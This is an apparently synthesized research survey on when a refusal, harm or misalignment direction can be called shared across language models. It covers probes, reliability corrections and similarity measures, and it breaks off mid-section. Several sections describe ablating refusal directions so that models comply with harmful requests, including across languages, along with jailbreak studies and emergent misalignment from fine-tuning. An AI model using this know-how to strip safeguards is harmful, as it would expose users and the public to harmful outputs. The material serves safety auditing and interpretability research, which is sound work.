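# Statistical standards for claiming that a safety-relevant direction is universal across models

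## What does it mean for two models to share a direction?

A direction in a language model is a line through the space of its internal activations along which some property of the text, such as how harmful a request is, rises or falls. Researchers find directions by recording a model's activations on contrasting sets of prompts, then use them to detect the property or change the model's behavior. Some researchers now report that the same direction exists in several models that differ in design and training. These models' activations have no common axes, so the claim depends on how "the same" is defined, and some definitions are much easier to satisfy than others.

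### Activations, probes and the refusal direction

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

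An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position for one input. The number of entries in it is the model's width, which is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for Qwen2.5-14B, two of the models in Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. An activation is therefore a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a vector of length one in that space. Their dot product measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

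A linear probe uses this number as a detector. A researcher records activations for a few hundred prompts labelled harmful or harmless and trains a linear classifier on them. The classifier scores a new activation x as w·x + b, where w is a fitted vector and b an offset. AUROC is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so perfect separation gives 1.0 and chance gives 0.5.

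Refusal is the best-known case. Developers train chat models to turn down harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of the activation that carries this behaviour. They took 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each one they averaged the activations on harmful instructions, averaged those on harmless instructions, and subtracted:

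r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This difference, scaled to length one, is the difference-in-means direction, written r̂. The subtraction gives a different candidate at every layer and token position, so they tested the candidates on held-out prompts and kept the most effective one. The best layer and position vary from model to model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used the same method with 128 training prompts of each type and selected layer 15 and the last token in Gemma 2 2B, but layer 20 and the eighth token from the end in Qwen 3 8B.

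With the direction in hand, one can intervene in two ways. Ablation deletes the component along r̂ from the activations at every layer and position:

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

Steering adds a multiple of the direction at one layer:

x′ = x + α r̂

Ablating the direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and steering with it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues called this result an existence proof and warned that it might not extend to models they had not tested. They also acknowledged that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

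A direction shared by several models would save a good deal of work. Models change often and labelled examples cost money, so an auditor with a working detector for one model would like to reuse it on the next. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) transferred a harm detector from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that passes information between tokens with a recurrent update instead of attention. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the transferred detector flagged 11.4 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than a detector trained on a handful of Falcon-Mamba's own labels.

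If the claim of a shared direction is false, people will trust a monitor on a model where it does not work. The failure would be hard to notice because a dot product always returns a number, and the log of a detector that misses every harmful request looks the same as the log of one that has received none.

### Why the raw cosine says nothing

The natural way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length one, the cosine is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. This sum is often undefined for directions from two different models. A direction in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, one in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, and no rule matches the coordinates of one to those of the other. For this reason, *Bilinear Coordinate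 Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026), which compares image models, uses raw cosines only for pairs of models whose directions have the same number of coordinates.

We can't directly compare directions from two models even when their activations have the same width. Suppose model A's activations have only two numbers, where the first measures how harmful a request is and the second measures how long it is. Harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so A's refusal direction, scaled to length 1, is (1, 0), and A refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2.

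Model B does the same computation as model A, but with its activations rotated 90° anticlockwise, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. B's activations average (−1, 3) on harmful prompts and (−1, 1) on harmless ones. Its refusal direction is (0, 1), and it refuses whenever the second number exceeds 2. The two models give the same answer to every prompt, but the cosine between their refusal directions is 0.

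If B's axes are A's turned through an angle θ, the cosine between the two refusal directions is cos θ, which is 0 for a quarter-turn and −1 for a half-turn. The cosine therefore measures how B's axes happen to be oriented relative to A's. In the quarter-turn example, ablating A's refusal direction (1, 0) in B would erase B's representation of length and leave refusal intact. Undoing the quarter-turn first makes the two refusal directions coincide.

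Real transformers allow the same freedom. Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that one can therefore rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing what the model does. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the rotated model gives the same output for any input. LayerNorm, a rescaling step in some transformers, is a small obstacle because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats one direction as special. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to remove this obstacle by rewriting the model in an equivalent form that folds the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

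In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied the rotation to a trained model of about 200 million parameters, built with a normalisation step that treats all axes alike. The test loss, initially about 3.02, changed by much less than it does between two random seeds. They also found that training favours some axes. In a typical layer of their standard model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which they tentatively attributed to Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately. So the coordinates, though arbitrary in principle, are somewhat less so in practice. But a preference for certain axes within each model does not establish which axes correspond across models.

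Separately trained copies of one small model show something close to the toy example. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m, whose width is 512, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a dictionary of features and rebuild them from it. An autoencoder from one run, applied unchanged to another, did worse at most internal layers than predicting the average activation. After a fitted rotation, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. Individual features matched much less well. Even after the rotation, the average correlation between their firing in the two runs was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Two models' activation spaces can therefore match well overall while particular directions in them match poorly.

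Raw cosines are meaningful between models with a common ancestor, because the successors inherit the base model's coordinates. Tsatsos trained harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to models that developers had trained further from those bases. The angles between the old and new directions were between 17° and 35°, and the AUROC of the transferred probes rose or fell by at most 0.027 on the main test set. Tsatsos also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who built models with hidden harmful behaviour and found that their detection directions transferred between models with the same base but not across bases.

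### Five claims of rising strength

To get past the coordinate problem, researchers run the same prompts through both models and fit an alignment map, a function that sends one model's activations to the other's. A direction estimated from the target model's own labelled examples is then a native direction. One estimated in a source model and carried across by the map is a transported direction. With these terms, "the models share a refusal direction" splits into five claims:

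1. A linear probe reads the property in each model, using that model's own data.
2. After alignment, the native directions of the two models correspond.
3. A direction transported from one model reads the property in the other.
4. The transported direction controls the behaviour there, and other directions of the same size do not.
5. All this holds across a stated population of models.

The order reflects how ambitious each claim is, not strict entailment between them. Tsatsos's probes kept their accuracy at an angle of up to 35°, so a direction can work well as a probe in a new model while only roughly matching that model's own direction.

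The results from Arditi and colleagues' 13 models support the first claim, although they may seem to support the fifth. Each model has some direction that governs refusal, and the causal tests inside each model are strong. But Arditi and colleagues estimated and tested each direction within a single model and never transferred one to another, so the results show that the same recipe works in all 13, not that the models share a direction. Two models could also both pass the first test because both encode alarming vocabulary. The probes in Tsatsos did beat a classifier that saw only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on prompts whose safe versions use alarming words on purpose ("How can I kill a Python process?"). But on a second set of prompts the margin fell as low as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that merely sounded harmful.

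Harm can be readable in two models without the models sharing a harm direction, as another two-dimensional example shows. Suppose both models represent how alarming a request's wording is and how bad its intent is, and the harmful prompts in the dataset score 1 on both while the harmless ones score 0. Model C represents intent four times as strongly as wording, so its mean difference is (1, 4). Model D does the opposite, so its mean difference is (4, 1). Probes in both models separate the two sets perfectly, even though the mean differences point in different directions.

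Now align them on a broader set of prompts, in which wording and intent vary independently and by equal amounts. The best-fitting rotation turns out to be no rotation at all, and the cosine between the two directions is 8/17, or about 0.47, an angle of 62°. Each model reads harm flawlessly, and the two directions largely measure different things. (A map with the freedom to stretch axes as well as turn them would send (1, 4) exactly to (4, 1) and report a perfect match, which is why the choice of map needs a section of its own.)

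Even a single real model can contain several directions for refusal. Cheng and colleagues used three methods to obtain refusal vectors for the same layer of the same model. The vectors' pairwise cosines were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet they acted through largely interchangeable sets of components. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds, from safety policy to requests that lack needed detail, and found distinct directions for them that behaved similarly under steering. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for judging a request harmful from one for refusing it. The same method applied to two models may therefore well find different refusal directions, so a low cosine after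 alignment does not show that the two directions have different functions.

If the native directions line up after alignment, we still need to know how closely unrelated directions would have matched and how much of the match came from the alignment map. Even a close, genuine match is geometric and doesn't show that the direction has any effect in the target model.

Carrying a probe from one model into another can partly test whether they share a direction. Bosco and Srinivasan carried a harm probe from Llama-3.1-8B into Falcon-Mamba-7B using only a rotation, which can turn the space but not reshape it. The transported probe and the native probe both reached an AUROC of 1.00, but two perfect scores show little about agreement. In a more informative test that withheld an entire category of prompts, the transported probe scored 0.75 and the native one 0.78. When the rotation was fitted on mismatched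 prompts, the transported probe's score fell to 0.33. This is good evidence that the transported direction detects harm in that pair, but a direction that detects harm well need not produce refusals. When Bosco and Srinivasan amplified the direction their detector uses, it did not control refusal.

Showing that control transfers therefore requires intervening in the target model and repeating the intervention with a different direction of equal size. This second test is a specificity control, needed because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model's output. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an effect as specific only if every control direction achieves less than half of it. Bosco and Srinivasan removed transported refusal directions in six source-target pairings and found that attack success rose about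 as much as when they removed the native direction, while a random direction sent through the same map raised it far less. Such a result shows that control transfers, but only between the models in the pair.

People usually mean the fifth claim when they call a direction "universal", and anyone making that claim has to name the population of models it covers. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the refusal representation is independent of architecture. Their main experiments cover seven models from four architecture families, but two of those families are represented by only one model each. The causal effect was weaker in one of these two models, the recurrent RWKV-6. The results are reasonable evidence that refusal does not depend on attention, but weak evidence about architectures in general. Even a representative sample of today's models would not show how models trained in some other way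 behave.

### Universal across languages, within one model

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "universal" to mean shared across languages within one model. Wang and colleagues translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages and estimated a refusal direction for each language. Because these directions lie in the same space, they can be compared by raw cosine similarity without an alignment map, and the similarities were consistently high. Ablating the English direction made the models comply with harmful requests in every language tested, and ablating the German, Chinese or Thai direction did the same, with compliance near or above 90% in the languages where the model had normally refused. Wang and colleagues report that in several model families, each model reuses its own direction across many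 languages. They did not transfer a direction from one model to another, so the result is not evidence for or against the second to fifth claims.

Results across languages show how much a universality claim depends on the population tested. The weak case was Yoruba, in which the models complied with most harmful requests before any intervention. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any intervention, that model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ablating the Belarusian direction raised compliance to 90% or more in all four languages. Ablating the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, and ablating the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%. Neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction increased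 compliance in its own language, but the model already refused few harmful requests in those languages.

Ivanova concludes that universality comes in degrees and depends on how reliably the model refuses in the source language. This is partly because difference-in-means returns a direction for any two sets of prompts, whether or not the model treats them differently. If the model barely distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, the direction may be mostly noise.

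## Is the direction stable within one model and across repeated training?

The simplest way to check whether a difference-in-means direction is mostly noise is to compare estimates from two halves of the data. Researchers can randomly split the harmful prompts in half, and likewise the harmless prompts, then compute one direction from the first halves and another from the second halves and take the cosine between them. Both directions belong to the same model, so the comparison needs no alignment map. If the cosine is low, there is little point in looking for the direction in another model.

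### How much the estimate moves

With a few hundred prompts, the direction depends little on which prompts are sampled. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed difference-in-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama2-7B-Chat. Random draws of 200 to 500 examples from sets of 1,000 gave vectors with cosines above 0.99 to one another, though overlap between the draws raised this figure slightly. With 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied too much to show any difference between prompt formats. Refusal studies tend to fall between these sizes. Cheng and colleagues used 128 prompts of each type, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used 32.

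Prompt format matters far more. Braun and colleagues presented the same examples in seven ways, for instance with the answer filled in, with an added instruction, or after five worked examples. Vectors from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, although they steered the model about equally well. A high split-half cosine therefore means only that more prompts of the same kind would give nearly the same direction, which can barely resemble the direction from another format.

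The layer and token position also change the estimate, and the best choice can depend on the use. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Joad and colleagues steered at layer 16 and the second-to-last token, but for ablation they chose layer 12 and the fifth-to-last token. Anyone who picks a layer for its high split-half cosine should measure that cosine again on fresh prompts, because the highest cosine among several dozen candidates will overstate the true value.

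Instead of splitting the dataset, some researchers use the bootstrap, drawing prompts with replacement, recomputing the direction and comparing it with the one from the full data. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did this 200 times for probe directions that track moral categories. The mean cosine similarity was 0.74 to 0.80 in the early layers and above 0.80, the study's threshold for stability, in the middle and late layers. The care/harm direction, the closest to a safety property, was the least stable.

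That threshold is less strict than it looks, because each bootstrap sample reuses the original prompts and so inherits their noise. If a difference in means is pure noise, the expected bootstrap cosine is still about 1/√2, or 0.71. A bootstrap cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.44 between two independent samples of the same size. This conversion is rough for probes, but it is a good reason to prefer comparing separate halves of the data.

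### The reliability ceiling

Suppose d is the difference in means that a model would show over unlimited prompts of a given kind. A finite sample gives d + e, where e is the sampling error. If the errors spread over many dimensions, the errors from two separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to d. The dot product of the two estimates is then about |d|², while the squared length of each is about |d|² + |e|². Their cosine is therefore

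r = |d|² / (|d|² + |e|²)

This is the reliability of the direction. It is 1 when there is no noise and close to 0 when there is nothing else.

Each half contains half the prompts, so its squared error is twice that of the full set. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the cosine between halves is h, the reliability of the direction from all the prompts is

r = 2h / (1 + h)

A split-half cosine of 0.67 gives a reliability of 0.80, for example, and one of 0.54 gives 0.70.

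Now take directions from two models, placed in a common space by an alignment map, and let c be their true cosine. If their errors are independent, the noise adds nothing to the dot product but makes both vectors longer. The result is

observed cosine ≈ c × √(r₁ × r₂)

Even if the two true directions are identical, the expected cosine between their estimates is only √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the estimates. This value is the reliability ceiling. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, the ceiling is √0.56, or about 0.75. An observed cosine of 0.60 then implies a true cosine of about 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

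Charles Spearman published this correction for correlations in 1904. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* to compare which jailbreak prompts succeed against different models. They collected 20 responses per prompt from each model and correlated the models' non-refusal rates. To estimate each model's reliability, they correlated the rates from its odd- and even-numbered responses and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. The noise comes from sampling responses, which is done separately for each model, so the errors are independent, as Spearman's correction requires.

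Comparisons of directions usually break this requirement, because they use the same prompts for both models. If the harmful set happens to include unusually long requests, they shift both estimates the same way, and this shared error adds to the dot product. In the example above, perfectly shared errors would contribute about 0.24 (√(0.20 × 0.30)) to the observed 0.60. The true cosine would be a little under 0.5, but the correction would still give 0.80. The remedy is to estimate one model's direction from half of the prompts and the other model's from the other half, and to fit the alignment map on a third set.

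The correction also magnifies errors when reliability is low. If both reliabilities are 0.2, the ceiling is 0.2, so an error of 0.05 in the observed cosine becomes 0.25 after correction, and the corrected value can exceed 1. Reports should always give the uncorrected cosine beside the corrected one, with an interval for each.

The correction also doesn't remove errors shared by both halves. If the harmful prompts are all longer than the harmless ones, both halves yield a direction that partly measures length, and the reliability is still excellent. Prompt format can cause the same problem. Two of Braun and colleagues' vectors could each have a reliability near 1 while the cosine between them is 0.07, and the correction would barely change that cosine.

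### Refusal has more than one direction

Even a perfectly reproducible direction may be one of many that would have the same effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until it met three conditions: ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it on harmless prompts left the output nearly unchanged.

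Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for sets of perpendicular vectors such that every combination of them with non-negative weights, which together form a cone, also controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as its dimension grew. In the Qwen family, this decline was faster in the smaller models.

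Low cosines are much less informative if refusal occupies a cone. Two directions drawn at random from a five-dimensional cone of this kind have an average cosine of 0.70, and two of its edges have a cosine of 0.

However, perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, the latter also weakened in the activations of later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore looked for pairs that meet a stricter condition, called representational independence, in which ablating either direction leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

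Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together broke refusal more often, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar gain. This suggests that the model has more than one refusal mechanism. But they optimised every direction on the same target responses, which they had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

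### Refusing the harmful and refusing the unknowable

Models also refuse requests that they cannot answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one set, the model should refuse to find a fictional character's phone number because none exists, and a private individual's because it is private. Two similar questions about public offices serve as controls. Subtracting the controls gives one direction for knowledge-based refusal and one for safety-based refusal.

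In six models (three chat models and a further-trained version of each), the directions for safety-based and knowledge-based refusals had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety-based refusals classified knowledge-based ones with 80% to 86% accuracy, but the reverse transfer reached only 58% to 63% (chance is 50%). Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show this difference.

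Son and colleagues also report that each direction, scaled to length one, has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between the two. These projections add no information beyond the cosines, because for two unit vectors with cosine c, the projection is always √((1 + c)/2). Even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71.

To check the cosine against chance, Son and colleagues randomly swapped the labels "knowledge" and "safety" within each matched set and recomputed the cosine, repeating this 1,000 times and counting how often the result was at least as high as the observed one. But swapping labels blends the two directions. If the original directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosine would be 0, but each blend would lie close to (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine between the blends would be close to 1.

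The null model here is therefore that the two kinds of refusal do not differ, when it should be that the two directions are unrelated. The more clearly the directions differ, the more often the exchanged cosines exceed the observed one, and if the directions are identical, a small p-value can arise only by chance. Counting the exchanged cosines at or below the observed one would soundly test whether the two kinds of refusal differ. Showing that the two directions are more alike than unrelated ones requires a comparison with unrelated directions. Son and colleagues do treat the test as a diagnostic, but their reason is that they chose the layer by looking at the same cosines.

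### What "the same direction" can mean

Joad and colleagues compared 11 refusal directions and found that steering with each had similar effects, even though the cosines between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Ablation distinguished the directions better. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that lacked needed detail or that it could not carry out. Whether two directions count as the same can therefore depend on the causal test used.

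A claim that two models share a direction has to specify what counts as a match. Under a strict definition, the same recipe (the same prompts, token position and rule for choosing a layer) must produce corresponding vectors in both models. Under a looser definition, the transported direction only has to be among the directions that control refusal in the target model, even if it is far from that model's own difference-in-means direction. The looser claim may well be more useful to an auditor, but it is easier to satisfy by chance because a five-dimensional region contains more directions than a line.

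Principal angles are the standard way to compare whole subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. To compute the angles, researchers put perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of two matrices, U and V. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The angles depend only on the subspaces, so two researchers who find different directions spanning the same subspace get angles of zero.

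Suppose two planes in three-dimensional space meet at 60°. They share a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 60°. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, summarizes the angles by their average squared cosine, which is 0.63 here. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which measures how well a steering subspace survives resampling, subtracts the average sine from 1, which gives 0.57. A reader cannot tell from either score that the planes have one direction fully in common, so it is better to report all the angles. A single transported direction makes only one angle with a subspace, and the cosine of that angle is the length of the direction's projection onto the subspace.

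Principal angles ignore sign, which matters for cones. Reversing every direction in a refusal cone leaves its span unchanged, so all the principal angles are zero, but steering along the reversed directions would suppress refusal instead of causing it. Distinguishing the two cones requires an intervention.

### Fine-tunes of one model

Repeated training can mean a new round of fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small dataset, or a new pretraining run. Fine-tuned versions of one model keep that model's activation axes, so raw cosine similarity is enough to compare their directions.

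The best-known result of this kind concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, extracted difference-in-means misalignment directions from fine-tunes of one checkpoint on different datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Nadaf similarly found that activations shifted in nearly the same direction in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matched size.

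Li and colleagues noticed that in datasets like these a user always asks for advice, so they tried other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the direction from medical advice had a mean cosine of 0.77 with the one from financial advice but −0.04 with one from insecure computer code. They also rewrote the medical dataset as code without changing its content. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the resulting direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. Fine-tuning on the reformatted data also produced less misalignment, so part of this drop may be noise in a weaker direction.

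Noise is a poor explanation for their intervention results, though. The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code fine-tune raised it to 15.28%. The comparison lacks a random-direction control for specificity, so it does not establish what the code direction does in the medical model. But the results are hard to reconcile with a single misalignment direction common to all fine-tunes.

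Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, can also share a location across models without fully sharing a function. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment directions in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to individual heads. Three head locations recurred in all the fine-tunes, but the activations at those locations were only partly interchangeable between models.

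The convergence that Soligo and colleagues found is therefore real for advice-style data, but it does not extend to every dataset that causes misalignment. Because the models all started from one checkpoint, the convergence is evidence about how fine-tuning changes a given model, and it provides very little evidence about whether separately trained models share a direction.

### New pretraining runs

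New pretraining runs end up with different axes, so McCann's autoencoders needed a fitted rotation to carry over from one run of Pythia-70m to the others. McCann's forum post on the experiment, *Features of SAEs are universal*, includes a baseline of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise scored 0.94 to 0.98 for reconstruction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Unrotated activations from the other Pythia runs averaged between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer.

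McCann uses the noise to show how badly raw transfer fails, but the same comparison also weakens the evidence from the rotated models. After rotation, the other runs scored 0.85 to 0.99, about the same as noise that contains no features. An autoencoder evidently needs little more than the right mean and covariance to score well, and aligning the axes of two runs can supply much of that. The correlations between individual features' firing after rotation, which were modest, are better evidence of whether the runs share particular features.

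In McCann's post, the feature vectors of autoencoders from different Pythia runs matched with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. This is puzzling because McCann also finds that the rotations between runs are statistically indistinguishable from random ones, and under a random rotation the feature vectors should match poorly. The autoencoders may have started training from the same initial vectors, which would make their feature vectors match for reasons unrelated to the models.

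McCann reports that steering with difference-in-means vectors transferred between Pythia runs without rotation had the opposite of the intended effect. McCann recommends rotating the vectors first, but only predicts that this will improve the results. So the experiment does not establish that a direction keeps its causal role in a new run.

Other work on pretraining seeds has mostly not compared directions between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released new Pythia runs, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained probes for seven language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech, and found that the probes improved along similar paths in every run. They also computed principal angles between successive checkpoints within a run, rather than between runs, and the angle fell to around 20° by the end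 of training. Some of that 20° may be noise in the probes, which a split-half test would reveal. Similar learning curves do not establish that the runs use corresponding directions, and none of the tasks concerns safety.

For safety, the closest evidence is behavioural. Chang and colleagues took 1-billion-parameter models from three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes and gave every model the same safety training twice, in different orders. They then tested each resulting model on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models with the same data but different pretraining seeds, and to 0.779 for models that also had different data. These correlations are corrected for sampling noise, so the drop reflects a real difference between runs. Repeating a run with the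 same seed on different hardware produced models that agreed with the original barely more than models from different seeds did.

These results are a reason not to treat one checkpoint as representative of its design, but they do not show whether the direction is stable across training runs. Two runs could share a refusal direction and still differ in which jailbreaks suppress it. No published study appears to estimate a refusal or misalignment direction in several pretraining runs of one design, align the runs, and compare the directions against a reliability ceiling. Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained models at three sizes, so such a study would not require new pretraining.

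## What do CKA, RSA and Procrustes measure, and can they detect one direction?

Separately trained models have no common axes, so comparing them requires either a fitted map or a score that does not depend on the axes. The three most common scores, centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and orthogonal Procrustes, compare how each model arranges the same prompts relative to one another. All three score a whole activation space, and a safety-relevant direction can be a very small part of it.

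### From activations to a score

To compute any of these scores, a researcher runs the same n prompts through both models and records one activation per prompt at a chosen layer and token position. Model A's activations form a matrix X with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, and model B's form a matrix Y. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same prompt, but their columns have no such correspondence. The researcher then centers both matrices by subtracting each column's mean.

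Linear CKA next computes a table of similarities between prompts, called the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ. The table is n × n whatever the model's width, and its entry for prompts a and b is the dot product of their activations. Rotating the activations by a matrix Q doesn't change the table, because QQᵀ is the identity for any rotation and so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The quarter-turn that reduced the raw cosine to 0 in the earlier toy example therefore leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

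CKA is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, each read as one long list of numbers:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here L = YYᵀ, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) explains that it is high when pairs of prompts with a large dot product in one model also have a large one in the other. CKA does not change when the activations are rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others.

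To compute RSA, a researcher measures the distance between every pair of prompts in model A (19,900 distances for 200 prompts), does the same in model B, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists. Only the order of the distances affects the score, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes, so squaring every distance in one model would not change it.

With Euclidean distance, RSA depends only on each model's Gram matrix K. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves this using the fact that the squared distance between prompts a and b is K(a,a) + K(b,b) − 2K(a,b). Correlation distance, another common choice, first subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates. That mean depends on the axes, so a rotation can change the score, which makes correlation distance a poor choice for models whose axes are arbitrary.

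Procrustes compares the activations themselves. The researcher finds the rotation or reflection that brings Y as close as possible to X and then measures how well the two match. The answer comes from the singular values s₁, s₂, … of XᵀY, which measure how strongly the two sets of activations vary together along their best-matched directions:

Procrustes similarity = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

A Procrustes score of 1 means that one model's activations rotate exactly onto the other's, up to overall scale. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this form normalized Bures similarity and compares it with CKA. CKA's numerator has the same singular values, but squared, so strong patterns count for even more.

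A rotation needs two spaces of equal width, but models often differ in width. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* solves this by reducing both models to the same number of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out that the definition of Procrustes does not specify this number, so the analyst has to choose it. The reduction also discards directions along which the activations vary little, and the harm direction may be one of them. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, instead use a rectangular map that places the narrower space inside the wider one without stretching it. This discards nothing, and the formula above applies unchanged.

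Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local score. For each prompt, the researcher lists the k closest prompts in each model and computes the fraction that appear in both lists, then averages over prompts. A change to a model's representations that keeps each prompt's k nearest neighbours the same leaves the score unchanged, even if it greatly distorts the larger distances.

| Measure | What it compares | Changes that do not affect it | What the analyst chooses |
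|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Dot products between all pairs of prompts | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Whether to replace the dot product with another kernel |
| RSA (Euclidean) | Order of the distances between all pairs of prompts | The same, plus anything that keeps the distances in order | Distance; type of correlation |
| Procrustes | Activations, after the best rotation | Rotation and reflection; uniform scaling if X and Y are first scaled to equal size | Scaling; treatment of unequal widths; formula for the score |
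| Mutual nearest neighbours | Each prompt's k closest prompts | Anything that keeps those neighbours the same | k; distance |

The analyst also chooses the prompts, the layer and the token position for every one of these measures.

### A missing harm direction barely lowers the score

A Gram matrix splits into separate patterns across the prompts:

K = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …

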